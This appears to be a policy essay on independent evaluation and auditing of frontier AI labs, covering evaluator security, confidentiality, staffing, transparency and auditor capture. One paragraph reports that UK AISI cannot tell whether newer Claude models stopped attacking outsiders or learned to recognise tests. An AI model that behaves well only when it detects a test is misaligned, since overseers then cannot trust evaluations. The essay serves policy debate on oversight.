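Developers have reason to worry about security. An evaluator with deep access may learn trade secrets or see details that would help an attacker, and attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it regards both incidents as near misses.

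Charnock and colleagues reply that working on site is safer than sending sensitive material to an evaluator. The company can supply the computers, log what the evaluators do and check what leaves the building. Other industries already work this way. European Central Bank inspectors, for instance, use lockable offices at the banks they examine and can read the relevant systems but not change them. Evaluators can also limit what their own colleagues know. In another post, METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. The strictest restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who discuss it only by codename. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the work of the team embedded there.

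These measures answer the objection for most purposes, although they won't stop an evaluator from remembering a valuable idea. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators wait before joining a competitor. If that restriction is strong enough, evaluators might pose less risk than the developer's own employees, who may be free to join a competitor at once.

A shortage of qualified people is harder to fix. METR is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which shows how few organisations can do this. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because reading its internal documents alone would take most of their time. He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedures.

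More funding could increase the supply of skilled evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors at several levels so that less experienced firms could take on simpler work. But they also worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise", and rapid growth makes that more likely. Until there are enough skilled evaluators, a law requiring every company to undergo a deep audit might lead to many shallow ones. It would make more sense to start with the few companies that build the most capable models.

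In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says that outside groups can play a valuable part, but she thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing" when there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. She wants the evidence to be public, because if experts issue verdicts based on evidence that nobody else can see, others can't challenge their reasoning or develop better standards.

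Her objection is stronger for tests of a model's conduct than for tests of misuse safeguards. UK AISI can't tell whether newer Claude models have stopped attacking outsiders or have learned to recognise the test, and an auditor's certificate would not resolve that uncertainty. But another team can privately check whether a universal jailbreak works on a product. Auditors could reasonably start with claims that can be checked this way and publish as much of their other evidence as security allows.

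The remaining objection is that clients capture their auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, who therefore have the same reasons as other contracted testers to avoid upsetting a developer. METR removes part of that incentive by refusing payment for this work, according to its *Featured Research*, though it accepts access and free use of models from the companies. Accenture also helps other companies adopt AI, so it may have its own reasons to want customers to trust the models it evaluates. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine, but acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding them.

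Disclosure and waiting periods would make capture easier to see and somewhat less rewarding, but developers would still choose their own evaluators. A public body could instead collect a fee from every large developer and assign the evaluators, though this would give the government more influence over what gets tested and published. After the White House stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, American testers would have reason to want a legal right to publish as well as a different source of funding.
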